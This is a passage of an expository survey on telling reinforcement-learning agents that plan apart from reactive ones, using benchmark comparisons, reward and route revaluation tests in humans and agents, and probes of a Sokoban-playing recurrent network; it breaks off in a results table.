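Successor features are designed for tasks in which the reward changes. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested them in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* on 13 tasks in a maze and with three simulated walking or running bodies. The agents learned from recorded movements without rewards. Each agent then received a new task, either as 10,000 states labelled with rewards or as a goal in the maze, and had to act without further training. Ten agents used successor features, each with a different way of learning the features, and one used forward-backward representations. For comparison, the team used TD3 to train a new reactive policy for every task on the same recordings with the rewards filled in.

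Averaged over all tasks and three sets of recordings, the forward-backward agent reached 81 per cent of TD3's score. The best successor-feature agent, whose features changed as little as possible from one state to the next while staying uncorrelated with each other, reached 74 per cent. On these tasks, an agent could avoid retraining for each new reward by accepting a score about a fifth lower than TD3's.

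Most of the other features worked in some environments and failed in others. In the maze, Touati and colleagues trained one network to compress and reconstruct the agent's coordinates, but its features did not lead to good policies. They think the network had nothing useful to learn, because the coordinates already describe the state. But coordinates make poor features for rewards. In the corridor, any multiple of the agent's position is largest at one end, so a reward of that form can't make the agent stop at cell 2.

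Suitable features can be very compact. On a ring of cells, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle θ are enough for every goal. If the weights are the cosine and sine of the goal's angle, the reward is

cos θ_goal · cos θ + sin θ_goal · sin θ = cos(θ − θ_goal),

which is largest at the goal and falls off on both sides. Two features are therefore enough for a ring of any size. On the four-legged robot, even random features did well, so those tasks reveal little about which features are good.

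Later work has changed the ranking. SUAF beat forward-backward representations on held-out rewards in grid environments. Bendib and colleagues gained 20 per cent by changing only the training tasks, which is more than the gap between Touati and colleagues' two best agents.

Touati and colleagues did not test a planner because they aimed to handle new rewards without planning. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a joint-embedding planner called PLDM with four goal-conditioned reactive policies and with HILP, whose policy can move in any chosen direction through a learned feature space. To choose actions, PLDM samples 500 action sequences and favours those whose predicted features are closest to the goal's.

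HILP is only a partial substitute for an agent with successor features. Both use regression to turn a reward into a task vector, but Di Ventura and colleagues classify HILP as a direct method because it learns the value of each action for a given task vector instead of storing predictions about future features.

Sobal and colleagues took agents trained to reach places in a pair of rooms and tested them on a new task, evading a pursuer for 100 steps. The goal-conditioned policies could not be tested because they accept only a place to reach. PLDM reversed the sign of its distance score, and HILP reversed its direction of travel. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and stayed farther from the pursuer. It treated the pursuer's current position as a fixed place to avoid and planned again at every step, without predicting the pursuer's movements.

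MuZero has generalized less well to new rewards. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. It outperformed a model-free agent on new goals within familiar tasks and on a set of 45 training tasks. Planning helped less on tasks outside that set.

This fits the concern that a model trained on some rewards may omit what other rewards depend on. But the team also gave MuZero extra training objectives, such as reconstructing images, and these also helped less on the new tasks. Missing information in the model may therefore be only part of the problem. MuZero's search also depends on its reward, value and policy predictions, which all come from the old tasks.

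### A new layout

A change of layout moves the walls or objects but keeps the goal and the basic rules the same. Anand and colleagues studied such changes with Procgen, a collection of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents on 500 levels per game and tested them on unseen ones. They compared MuZero with a model-free agent that used the same code, network architecture and replay method, but learned with a Q-learning loss and chose actions without tree search.

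MuZero did better than this agent on the new levels, and training it to also predict features of later observations improved its performance further. After 30 million frames, it outperformed earlier model-free methods that had trained on 200 million. With the extra objectives, it needed fewer training levels to perform well.

Anand and colleagues' experiment has unusually strict controls, but it doesn't show that looking ahead during play caused the result. They count both search when acting and training losses that rely on the model as "planning". Learning a model can also improve the network's features, which would help a reactive policy too. To separate this effect from planning, they also tested a Q-learning agent with an added model.

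Hamrick and colleagues tested search at test time more directly by training MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then varying the number of simulations in new ones. With the learned model, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations and then reduced it. With the true simulator, the improvement was somewhat larger, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but performance levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Hamrick and colleagues note that if the value and policy networks don't generalise, they mislead the search, but if they do, it is unclear why the agent needs a model.

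Sobal and colleagues' more recent results are much more favourable to planning. Their agents saw an image of a small maze and had to steer a point with momentum to a goal at least three cells away. They trained on a million random moves split among 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. On a single fixed maze, every method succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. On new layouts, PLDM generalised best, even after training on only five mazes, while the other methods, including HILP, did worse as the layouts became less like the training mazes.

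One likely reason is that a model has less to learn. Whether a wall blocks the next move depends on a small area around the agent, and the rule is the same in every maze. The best direction to a distant goal depends on the whole layout, so a reactive policy has to learn a much more complicated function from the same five examples. PLDM also scores a plan by the predicted distance to the goal in feature space instead of using a value network trained on old mazes, which was a weak point of MuZero's search. This distance must also carry over to new mazes, however.

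### Longer routes than the recordings contain

An agent may have to complete a task that is longer than anything in its training data. Suppose a corridor agent has recordings of walks from cell 0 to cell 2 and others from cell 2 to the gem, but none of the whole route. To get from cell 0 to the gem, it has to combine the two segments, which researchers call stitching.

Sobal and colleagues tested stitching in two rooms connected by a door, where the longest crossings take about 90 steps. They shortened the training episodes from 91 steps to 64, 32 and 16, while keeping the total amount of data roughly constant. With short episodes, the goal-conditioned policies failed, but HILP still did well, and PLDM could learn a good model and combine steps when it planned.

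In another version, no recorded trajectory passed through the door. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached a goal in the other room, averaged over three training runs with 3 million recorded steps each. GCBC imitates the recorded actions, while GCIQL, CRL and HIQL learn values for reaching goals.

| Method | Good recordings | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
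| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

The goal-conditioned policies learn from pairs of a state and a goal on the same trajectory, so none of their training pairs had the agent in one room and the goal in the other. Drawing goals at random from other trajectories did not help them generalise. HILP can use short pieces of movement to learn how to move in a given direction, and Sobal and colleagues think its feature space makes these pieces easy to join.

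PLDM did much worse than HILP here, so planning with a learned model isn't always the best way to stitch. PLDM's lead over HIQL is uncertain, because the difference was 8 percentage points and the standard deviation of HIQL's results was 14.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger set of stitching tests, with 85 datasets for walking, object handling and drawing. In the paper's example of stitching, an agent moves two objects in one episode by joining two single-object movements that no recording shows together. The longest walking task takes at least 3,000 steps, and a puzzle for a robot arm has up to 24 subtasks. The earlier benchmarks listed in the paper had at most about 400 steps and four subtasks.

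An OGBench goal is a complete final state, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. Such a goal can require events to happen in order if the earlier steps affect the final state. For example, "at the gem with a key" forces the corridor agent to get a key before it reaches the gem. But a final state cannot express "visit cell −2, then cell 4" in a corridor without keys, because an agent that went straight to cell 4 would end up in the same state.

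OGBench also has single-task variants, in which the agent trains with rewards for one fixed goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses these variants for all its experiments. The variants still test long routes and stitching, but not whether the same agent can switch to a new goal.

None of these studies compares a reactive policy, an agent with successor features and a planner on the same explicitly ordered goals. Farebrother and colleagues come close by comparing policies used directly, generalized policy improvement and planning, but their robots had to reach a destination or arrange cubes, with no prescribed list of subgoals.

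*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) includes a navigation task with a key, but its agent combines two of the designs. The agent uses the successor representation to group states into regions, such as rooms, learns how to move between neighbouring regions, and plans a route through them. This design could be useful for sequential goals, but its performance cannot be attributed to either component alone.

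### Poor or scarce data

The amount and quality of data can reverse the ranking of methods. With 3 million steps of good recordings, PLDM had the lowest success rate of the six methods in the two rooms. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the model-free methods benefit more from skilled trajectories because they learn a policy directly. PLDM learns only what each action does, so it benefits less when the recorded actions are well chosen.

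PLDM has the advantage when data are scarce. Trained on only a few thousand steps, it succeeded in almost half of the test episodes, more than any model-free method. HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods to reach its perfect score.

The team also replaced the purposeful movements in the recordings with random ones. The average distance between the farthest points of a trajectory fell from 28 pixels to about 10, in two rooms with a combined width of 64 pixels. HILP and PLDM performed better than the goal-conditioned policies, probably for the same reason as with short episodes. If recorded trajectories stay near their starting points, a goal-conditioned policy is trained on few distant goals. A random step still shows what an action does, so it remains useful for learning a model.

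These results support using a reactive policy when there are plenty of good recordings of the relevant task, since it is then both fast and effective. A planner is more attractive when the recordings are few or random, or when the layout will change. However, Sobal and colleagues tested only simple navigation with deterministic dynamics, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the findings apply to physical robots.

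### Unequal tuning, networks and computing time

Such comparisons rarely treat the methods equally. In the two-room experiments, Sobal and colleagues adjusted PLDM's learning rate and the weights of its training objectives for each dataset, but used one set of values per competing method for all datasets. Some of PLDM's robustness to poor data may therefore come from better tuning. The maze comparison was fairer in this respect, because they tuned every method separately for each number of training layouts.

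Differences in network architecture are a bigger concern in the mazes. In the two rooms, PLDM used the same type of image encoder as its competitors. For the mazes, it had its own convolutional network, which kept a map-like grid of features and applied the same local rules across the whole image. This design suits learning how walls affect movement. Giving the reactive policies the same network would show how much of PLDM's success on new layouts came from planning.

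PLDM also used far more computing time to choose actions. A 200-step episode in the two rooms took 13.4 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. If a robot had to respond within a few milliseconds, a slightly less successful reactive policy could be the better choice.

Park and colleagues tested many settings for their reference implementations, and several established methods then did better than their original developers had reported. When a new method beats an old one by a few points, some of the gap may reflect how much effort went into tuning each.

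### From a score to a mechanism

These comparisons can show which complete agent handles a particular change, and removing one component can show how much that component contributes. The comparisons are less useful for classifying an unfamiliar network, because the same score can have different causes. MuZero scored 90.3 without search at test time and 100 with it. An observer could not tell from a score of 95 alone whether an unknown agent was a planner or a well-trained reactive policy.

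Success in a new layout is also ambiguous, because a reactive policy trained on thousands of mazes may have learned a rule that works in most new ones, or it may have learned to simulate routes internally.

An agent that fails at a task may still have a model. Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agent had a perfect simulator during breadth-first search, but it played worse than its own policy network did alone because it misjudged the positions that the search reached.

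## Behavioural tests: changing the reward, the route or the goal

In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes one part of a task, lets the agent learn about the change there, and then observes its choices in another part. Psychologists use such tests to study how people and other animals make decisions. If the change is chosen well, agents with a reactive policy, successor features or a world model should each choose differently, so the test can reveal more about an agent's mechanism than its overall score does.

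### Six states and three changes

Suppose a task has six states in two chains. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which gives a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, state 1 is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and state 2 is worth 0.81, so an agent that can choose where to start should choose state 1.

Three agents learn this task. The first stores one value per state. The second stores the rewards and a row of successor predictions for each state. The row for state 1 has 1 for state 1 itself, 0.9 for state 3 and 0.81 for state 5. The third stores the rewards and where each state leads.

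The experimenter now swaps the two rewards and starts every new episode in state 3 or 4. All three agents learn that state 3 is now worth 0.9 and state 4 is worth 9, but none of them revisits states 1 and 2. When the agents are asked to choose a starting state again, the first still has a cached value of 8.1 for state 1. The second multiplies its old prediction of 0.81 by the new reward of 1 and gets the correct value, 0.81. The third gets the same answer by following the chain from state 1.

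The experimenter can instead swap the routes, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 to state 5, and leave the rewards unchanged. The successor agent corrects its row for state 3, but its row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, so it values state 1 at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Only the agent with the model finds the correct value of 0.81.

The third kind of change, policy revaluation, puts a new reward where the old policy seldom went. Suppose state 4 has a second exit to an empty state 7, which the agent learned to ignore. A reward of 30 appears in state 7, and the agent discovers it from state 4. State 2 is now worth 0.81 × 30 = 24.3, but state 7 has zero weight in the successor row for state 2.

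The table shows how much each agent thinks states 1 and 2 are worth after each change.

| Change | Correct | Cached values | Successor predictions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |
| Routes swapped | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 |
| New reward in state 7 | 8.1 and 24.3 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 24.3 |

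A policy trained with PPO should behave like the agent with cached values, because the new episodes provide no training signal that would change its choice at the start.

The successor agent would pass the last test if one of its stored policies went from state 4 to state 7, because it could then use GPI to find the value of 24.3 immediately. The results also depend on the distance between the choice and the change. An agent with cached state values and a one-step model would pass all three tests, because it could look ahead from state 1 to state 3, which already has an up-to-date value. Adding a state between 1 and 3, and another between 2 and 4, would reveal this agent's limited lookahead, because one step would no longer reach the updated values.

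### Revaluation in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on tasks much like this one. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games in which they watched two chains of three images, each ending in a reward. They then saw the chains again from the middle image onwards. The rewards had changed places in eight games, the links between the second and third images had changed in another eight, and nothing important had changed in the remaining four. Finally, participants rated their preference between the starting images.

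Participants' preferences shifted towards the better starting state after both kinds of change, but shifted more after a change of reward. Participants also took longer to answer after a change of route. An agent with only successor predictions would not have adjusted to the new routes at all, and an agent with only a model would have adjusted equally well to both changes.

People with a complete model could still produce this pattern if they learned new links more slowly than new rewards. The second experiment therefore added policy revaluation, in which only a reward changes. Its 88 participants steered a figure through the rooms of a castle and made one test choice in each condition. The odds of switching to the better first move were about twice as high after a reward change as after either a route change or a policy change. If people were only slow to learn links, they should have found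 the policy change as easy as the reward change. A mixture of successor predictions and a model fitted the results best.

Researchers traditionally took success after either a reward change or a route change as a sign of model-based learning, according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. But a successor agent can also succeed after a reward change, so that result alone doesn't show that an agent is model-based. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that ordinary model-free learning can produce seemingly model-based choices if its input is a successor representation.

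### When the standard pattern fails

A larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), found a different result for policy changes. It tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a ten-state task set in either a virtual apartment or a virtual bar. The first four trials took each participant down all four possible paths. Participants then completed 20 more trials, followed by nine that began halfway along the paths and taught them about a change. Finally, they made five test choices from the start, without feedback.

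The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task adapted well to new rewards, but after a route change they switched no more often than they did by mistake in a control condition. Successor predictions would produce this pattern. However, the participants adapted to policy changes as well as to reward changes, which a standard successor agent should not be able to do.

One possible explanation is that their successor predictions described random movement instead of the policy they had settled on. In the example with seven states, an agent that expects to take both exits from state 4 equally often gives states 6 and 7 a weight of 0.405 each. After the reward of 30 appears, it values state 2 at 0.405 × 1 + 0.405 × 30 = 12.6, which is enough to make it switch, but it still fails when the routes change. The four forced trials covered every path once, which may have encouraged such predictions.

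The other explanation is a model that learns links more slowly than rewards, which the castle experiment had seemed to rule out. Musial and colleagues prefer the successor account because it fitted the choices somewhat better and because participants responded faster after route changes than after reward changes, although planning a new route should take time. They did not preregister either explanation, and their data cannot fully separate the two.

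In the bar, both groups of drinkers showed a smaller gap between their responses to reward changes and route changes, and seemed to rely more on cached values. High-risk drinkers did not use successor predictions more than low-risk drinkers.

Before testing people, the team simulated every design on the task. The standard successor agent produced the expected pattern only when it discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed after every kind of change, including the reward changes that it should handle in principle. Researchers therefore need to simulate each design on the exact task they plan to use, rather than rely only on a table of predictions like the one above.

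### Measuring the mixture choice by choice

One test choice after a long training phase provides little information about an individual. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, designed a game that provides information on every round. On each trip, the 100 participants chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there. Each boat had its own chance of holding treasure. Between trips, one of the four boats came to the participant directly and revealed whether it had treasure. Participants had to work out for themselves what this meant for the islands.

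A model-based agent values an island by its better boat, while a successor agent averages the values of the boats, weighted by how often it has chosen each. Suppose an agent has taken the first boat nine times out of ten, and the first boat has treasure with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. If the second boat's probability rises to 0.9, the model-based value of the island rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but the successor value rises only from 0.75 to 0.81. A successor agent should therefore respond mainly to news about boats it usually picks, whereas a model-based agent should respond to news about a boat mainly when the island's other boat is unlikely to have treasure.

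Participants showed both effects, and their mixture of the two strategies changed during the game. Successor predictions received an estimated 60 per cent of the combined weight after the treasure probabilities changed but the better boat at each island stayed the same. Their share fell to 34 per cent after changes that reversed which boat was better. People thus relied less on stored predictions when their own future choices had become harder to predict.

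Different measurements from the same task can favour different mechanisms. In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, people learned the layout of a museum whose rooms formed separate wings. A successor model explained their response times best, while a model that explicitly represented the wings explained their choices best.

Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, used reaction times to study how people learn such predictions. They found a large role for eligibility traces, which let one observation update several earlier states at once instead of only the last. This speeds up learning, but it wouldn't fix a successor agent's failure in the six-state task, because a trace updates only states visited in the current episode and the relearning episodes never pass through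 state 1.

### Old routes to new goals

People also reuse parts of old solutions when they pursue new goals. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) propose in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* that people prepare for such goals in advance. In their algorithm, Multitask Preplay, an agent that passes something it might want later imagines going to it and trains a goal-conditioned value network on the imagined steps. If that later becomes its goal, the agent uses the learned values to choose actions without planning. Like Dreamer, it uses a model in training and acts reactively.

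In one grid-world experiment, 100 participants learned to fetch some objects and then had to fetch a new one near a familiar route. A shortcut had opened, reducing the best path from 61 steps to 55. People partly reused the old route 63 per cent of the time. Depth-first search, which plans once the new goal is given, reused it 39 per cent of the time, and breadth-first search never did. Multitask Preplay succeeded in 98 per cent of trials and reused the old route in over 99 per cent.

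Methods that stored predictions without simulating future steps mostly failed to reach the new object. An agent with successor features succeeded in about 8 per cent of trials, and one with hindsight experience replay in about 6 per cent. The agents had never taken the last few steps to the object in training, so their stored predictions did not cover those steps.

Carvalho and colleagues argue that Multitask Preplay matches people best, since it is the only method tested that solves the new task and also tends to take the old route. However, people's rate of reusing the old route was closer to that of depth-first search. Response times are better evidence that people prepare in advance. In another experiment, people made their first move slightly faster from a place on a familiar route than from an unfamiliar place, even though the familiar place was farther from the goal (56 steps rather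 than 44). An agent that planned from scratch should have needed more time to plan the longer path.

The team repeated the route-reuse test in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where people saw only their immediate surroundings during the test. They reused old routes about 67 per cent of the time, whether or not they had known during training which object they would later need. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for imagined practice is indirect, and that in some experiments people might have avoided unfamiliar paths because those paths seemed risky. The algorithm also had a perfect model of each environment, which a person would have to learn.

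### Replay between the change and the test

The six-state predictions assume that an agent does nothing between learning about a change and making its choice. Dyna algorithms break this assumption by replaying remembered or simulated experience in the background. After the routes change, an agent with cached values may know that state 3 is now worth 0.9. If it replays an old step from state 1 to state 3, it can update the value of state 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It will then pass the test by looking up a cached value.

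People may do something similar when they rest. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, scanned the brains of 24 participants during a two-stage task in which the rewards changed. Brain activity that suggested replay during rest periods predicted how well people adjusted their first choice afterwards. People whose brains responded more strongly to uncertainty also showed more replay and more replanning. This fits prioritised sweeping, an algorithm that updates the states that could have led to a surprising outcome. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that replay caused the better choices.

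Many artificial agents routinely replay experience during training. An agent with hindsight experience replay keeps sampling old transitions from its store while it learns about the change. Stored steps from state 1 to state 3 will spread the new value back to state 1, while those from state 3 to state 5 will pull state 3 towards its old value. The test result then depends on how many of each the agent happens to sample. A researcher can empty the store before the change, or test the agent after different amounts of background training.

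### State codes that imitate planning

The two-step task, a popular test of planning, doesn't need a separate relearning phase. In a typical version, a left move usually leads to room A and sometimes to room B, while a right move does the reverse. The chance of reward in each room drifts over time. Suppose the agent goes left, ends up in room B by a rare transition and finds a reward. A simple agent with cached values becomes more likely to go left again, whereas an agent with a model becomes more likely to go right, because that usually leads to room B.

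Musial and colleagues point out that successor predictions also produce the second pattern, because the task changes only rewards. A reactive agent can produce it as well if its state includes the room that last gave a reward. Suppose that room has an 80 per cent chance of paying again and the other room 20 per cent, and that common transitions happen 70 per cent of the time. When room B paid last, going right succeeds with probability

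0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62,

and going left with probability 0.38. Q-learning can store these two numbers like any others. After enough practice, the agent follows the rule "if B paid last, go right" without predicting where the move leads.

A recurrent network can learn such a state code for itself. Jensen calls the general approach meta-reinforcement learning. Training across many related tasks teaches the network to adapt to a new one through its internal state, so its weights can then stay fixed. Jensen discusses a model of the prefrontal cortex based on this idea.

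The boats game has the same weakness. Kahn and Daw could exclude ordinary model-free learning about the islands, because participants saw no island when a boat came to them. But a network trained on millions of rounds could still learn to choose an island whenever one of its boats had just given a reward, and could also take the other boat's recent results into account. An experimenter could test for such a rule by moving the boats to different islands after training. To choose correctly, the agent would then have to combine the new locations with the rewards, because its old rule would lead it to the wrong island.

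### Testing a network that no longer learns

Trained networks are also hard to test this way because researchers usually freeze their weights before testing. A frozen feedforward policy cannot learn from seeing state 3 lead to state 6, as a person can, so it would fail the relearning test simply because its weights are frozen. Even a MuZero agent would fail if its dynamics network had stored the old route and could not update it.

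A researcher can instead convey the change through the network's input, by drawing a new wall if the network sees a map, or by letting it observe the change earlier in the same episode if it has memory. But broad training may already have included such changes. A reactive policy may have learned a suitable response to each, and a successor network may have learned different predictions for different maps, so either might pass a route test that its six-state counterpart would fail.

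A more informative test uses a kind of change that never occurred in training. For example, researchers could train a network on corridors in which the keys move but the walls never do, then add a wall. Success would be harder to attribute to a memorised response, although the network might still have learned a general rule about obstacles. Failure would also be ambiguous, because the network may not recognise a wall in an unfamiliar place.

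Researchers can also unfreeze the weights and fine-tune the network on episodes that start in states 3 and 4. This would leave the entry for state 1 unchanged in a table, but a network shares weights across all states. Lowering the value of state 3 may therefore also lower the value of state 1 because the two look alike, and the agent would pass the test by accident. As a control, researchers can fine-tune another copy of the network on a state that resembles state 1 as closely as state 3 does but isn't connected to state 1. If the value of state 1 falls just as far, resemblance explains the change.

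The result can also depend on which part of the network uses a representation. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* describes simulated agents with a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses moves. Each part received either a successor representation or a simple code with one unit for each location. The agents kept learning after a reward and a punishment swapped places. Giving the successor representation to the critic reduced the extra steps they needed after the swap, while giving it to the actor increased them. When only the actor received the successor representation, 148 of 500 runs hit the step limit before the agent had reached the new reward location 20 times, compared with at most 5 for any other combination.

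### Detours

A detour test can reveal whether an agent tracks its location or just continues a familiar sequence. For example, a researcher can train a sequence model on recorded taxi routes to predict the next turn from the destination and the turns so far. The researcher can then replace one of the model's turns with a different legal turn and check whether the rest of the route exists on the map and still ends at the destination.

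A simple test in the corridor is to force the agent's second move to be left. An agent that has memorised "right, right, right, right" normally reaches the gem from cell 0. After the forced move, it is back at cell 0, completes its list with two steps right and stops at cell 2. An agent that tracks its position walks four more steps and reaches the gem.

The second agent may still be reactive, although tracking position is a substantial achievement for a model that receives only turns as input. Once it identifies its position as cell 0, the stored rule "step right" is enough to choose the next move. Training on wandering routes would also make recovery easier, because it would give the model practice in continuing from more places.

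A road closure tests planning better if the driver has to turn off before reaching it. A reactive driver that discovers the barrier only on arrival may still find a way round it and reach the destination. A planner that already knows about the closure should choose a different road at the start. The researcher therefore needs to record the first turn where the routes differ, as well as whether the driver arrives. But an early turn could still be a stored response if the training routes included that closure.

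### Foraging agents

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a recurrent network trained with PPO in ForageWorld, a more open environment. The agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators on a grid of 96 × 96 cells. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. Each time the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena, so it cannot memorise where the patches are.

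The agent first explored in loops that returned to its starting point, then moved more directly between patches it had already found. It preferred patches it had visited recently and those that had yielded more food. Its training did not reward exploration for its own sake, but did include an extra objective of tracking its position relative to the starting point, which encouraged the more complex behaviour.

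Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's future position from its internal activity. The decoder was highly accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they interpret as a strong sign of implicit planning. They acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning its route, because an agent heading for food might instead be deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic.

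The decoder result is similarly ambiguous, because an agent's movements can be predictable without a plan. If an agent in the corridor always steps right, an observer can predict its position several moves ahead from its current cell alone. A forager that remembers its patches and usually takes the same route between them would also be predictable. To test for a plan, researchers could compare the decoder with one that receives only the agent's position, recent movements and patch history. They could also block the way to a patch and check whether the decoded future changes before the agent turns.

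### A test battery for keys in order

The tests can be combined for an agent that collects keys in sequence. Suppose the agent starts in a hall between two wings and must collect a red key, then a blue key, and then reach a gem worth 1. The blue key doesn't count until the agent has the red one. In the left wing, the red key is two steps from the hall, the blue key four and the gem six. In the right wing, the keys are swapped, so the agent must walk past the blue key to the red one, go back for the blue one and then walk to the gem, for a total of ten steps.

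The door locks behind the agent, so its first step determines which wing it uses. With a discount of 0.9, the left wing is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and the right wing 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. Training should sometimes force the agent through the right door so that it learns both wings.

In each of the first three tests, a fresh copy of the agent learns about one change in episodes that start at the blue key with both keys in hand. The researcher then puts the agent back in the hall without keys and records which door it chooses. In the fourth test, the agent receives as its goal a new order that it has not practised.

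| Change | Left and right values | Reactive policy | Successor features | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left gem falls to 0.5 | 0.27 and 0.35 | left | right | right |
| A wall adds six steps before the left gem | 0.28 and 0.35 | left | left | right |
| A prize of 3 appears in a side room of the right wing | 0.53 and 1.05 | left | left, unless a stored policy visits the room | right |
| The order becomes blue, then red | 0.35 and 0.53 | no reliable choice | no preference, unless its features and policies cover this order | right |

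The prize is in a room that was empty during training, ten steps from the hall by the shortest valid route. The successor column assumes that the features distinguish the two gems and register the prize. The last column assumes that the model tracks both keys, has learned the change and can search far enough. In the wall test, the search must extend at least four steps ahead to reach the part of the route that the agent has relearned. In the prize test, it must extend six steps.

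One useful control is a change that should not affect the agent's choice. If the left gem falls only to 0.8, the left wing is still worth 0.43, and the agent should stay with it. An agent that switches anyway may have become unstable during fine-tuning. As a second control, another copy of the agent should experience each change in full episodes from the hall. If this copy never learns to switch, the change may be too hard for the agent to detect, and failure in the main test means little.

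A single choice between two doors can also be correct by chance. Researchers should vary the lengths of the wings, swap left and right, and test several independently trained networks. An agent that guessed would have only about a 2 per cent chance of choosing correctly in at least 15 of 20 independent layouts.

An agent that switches in the first test but not in the second or third fits the successor account. One that switches in all of them might be searching a model, but replay or broad training could also explain it. Researchers can make replay a less likely explanation by emptying the store of old experience, and broad training a less likely one by withholding whole kinds of change from training. They can also vary how long the agent computes before its first move, since some Sokoban networks play better with extra computing time.

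The order test needs a task in which both orders are possible. If a game's locks force the agent to take the keys in one order, the agent's success doesn't show whether it could follow another. The researcher can still change the rewards and routes in such a game, provided the agent has at least two ways to complete the sequence.

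## Inside model-free agents that play Sokoban

It is hard to distinguish, with behavioural tests, an agent that plans from one that has learned a good response to every kind of change it met in training. Researchers can learn more by looking inside the network, and have done so in unusual detail for a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network's activations contain routes for the boxes, even though nobody designed it to hold a model or to search. Researchers have changed its moves by editing those routes.

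### A game of irreversible pushes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 × 8 squares. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gets another 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step.

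The rules let the agent fill the targets in any order, but the layout often requires a particular one. For example, there may be a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, with a box right beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns 1 immediately but seals the corridor, so the agent can never earn the reward of 10 for finishing the level. It has to push the near box aside and get the far box onto its target before coming back for the near one.

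*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network. Each of its layers keeps a grid of memory that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square. A layer updates each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The standard version has three layers and runs the whole stack three times, called ticks, before every move. The network also feeds a summary of the whole grid back into every layer, so some information can travel faster than one square at a time.

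Training is model-free. An actor-critic method related to PPO adjusts the weights according to reward, and the training objective does not include predicting the next board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3 per cent of new levels of the kind it had trained on. They note that DRC agents have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban.

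### Waiting before the first move

The first sign of planning was that the network plays better if it has to wait. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that showing the network the first board ten times before letting it move raised its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. The board doesn't change during the wait, so a policy without memory would gain nothing from it. An earlier study by the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the trained network often pauses before acting even when it isn't made to wait.

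Bush and colleagues measured how much waiting the dead-end corridor requires. They built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and made the agent stand still for up to five steps, which gave it three more ticks per step.

| Corridor length | Waiting steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Every four extra squares add about one step. We would expect this delay if a search worked back from the far box to the corridor entrance. But a learned rule such as "never block a corridor that contains a box" could produce the same delay, because a network with mostly local connections needs time to pass information about a distant box to the entrance.

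### Reading out a plan

Bush and colleagues therefore looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network would store it square by square, so they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction of the agent's next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The correct labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

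The probes were linear, and the smallest ones took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a given square. A probe can sometimes solve a problem that the network hasn't solved, so the team trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board for comparison. The table gives average F1 scores for the middle layer, calculated from the results for each direction. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

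| Probe | Agent's next step | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| One square, network | 0.86 | 0.93 |
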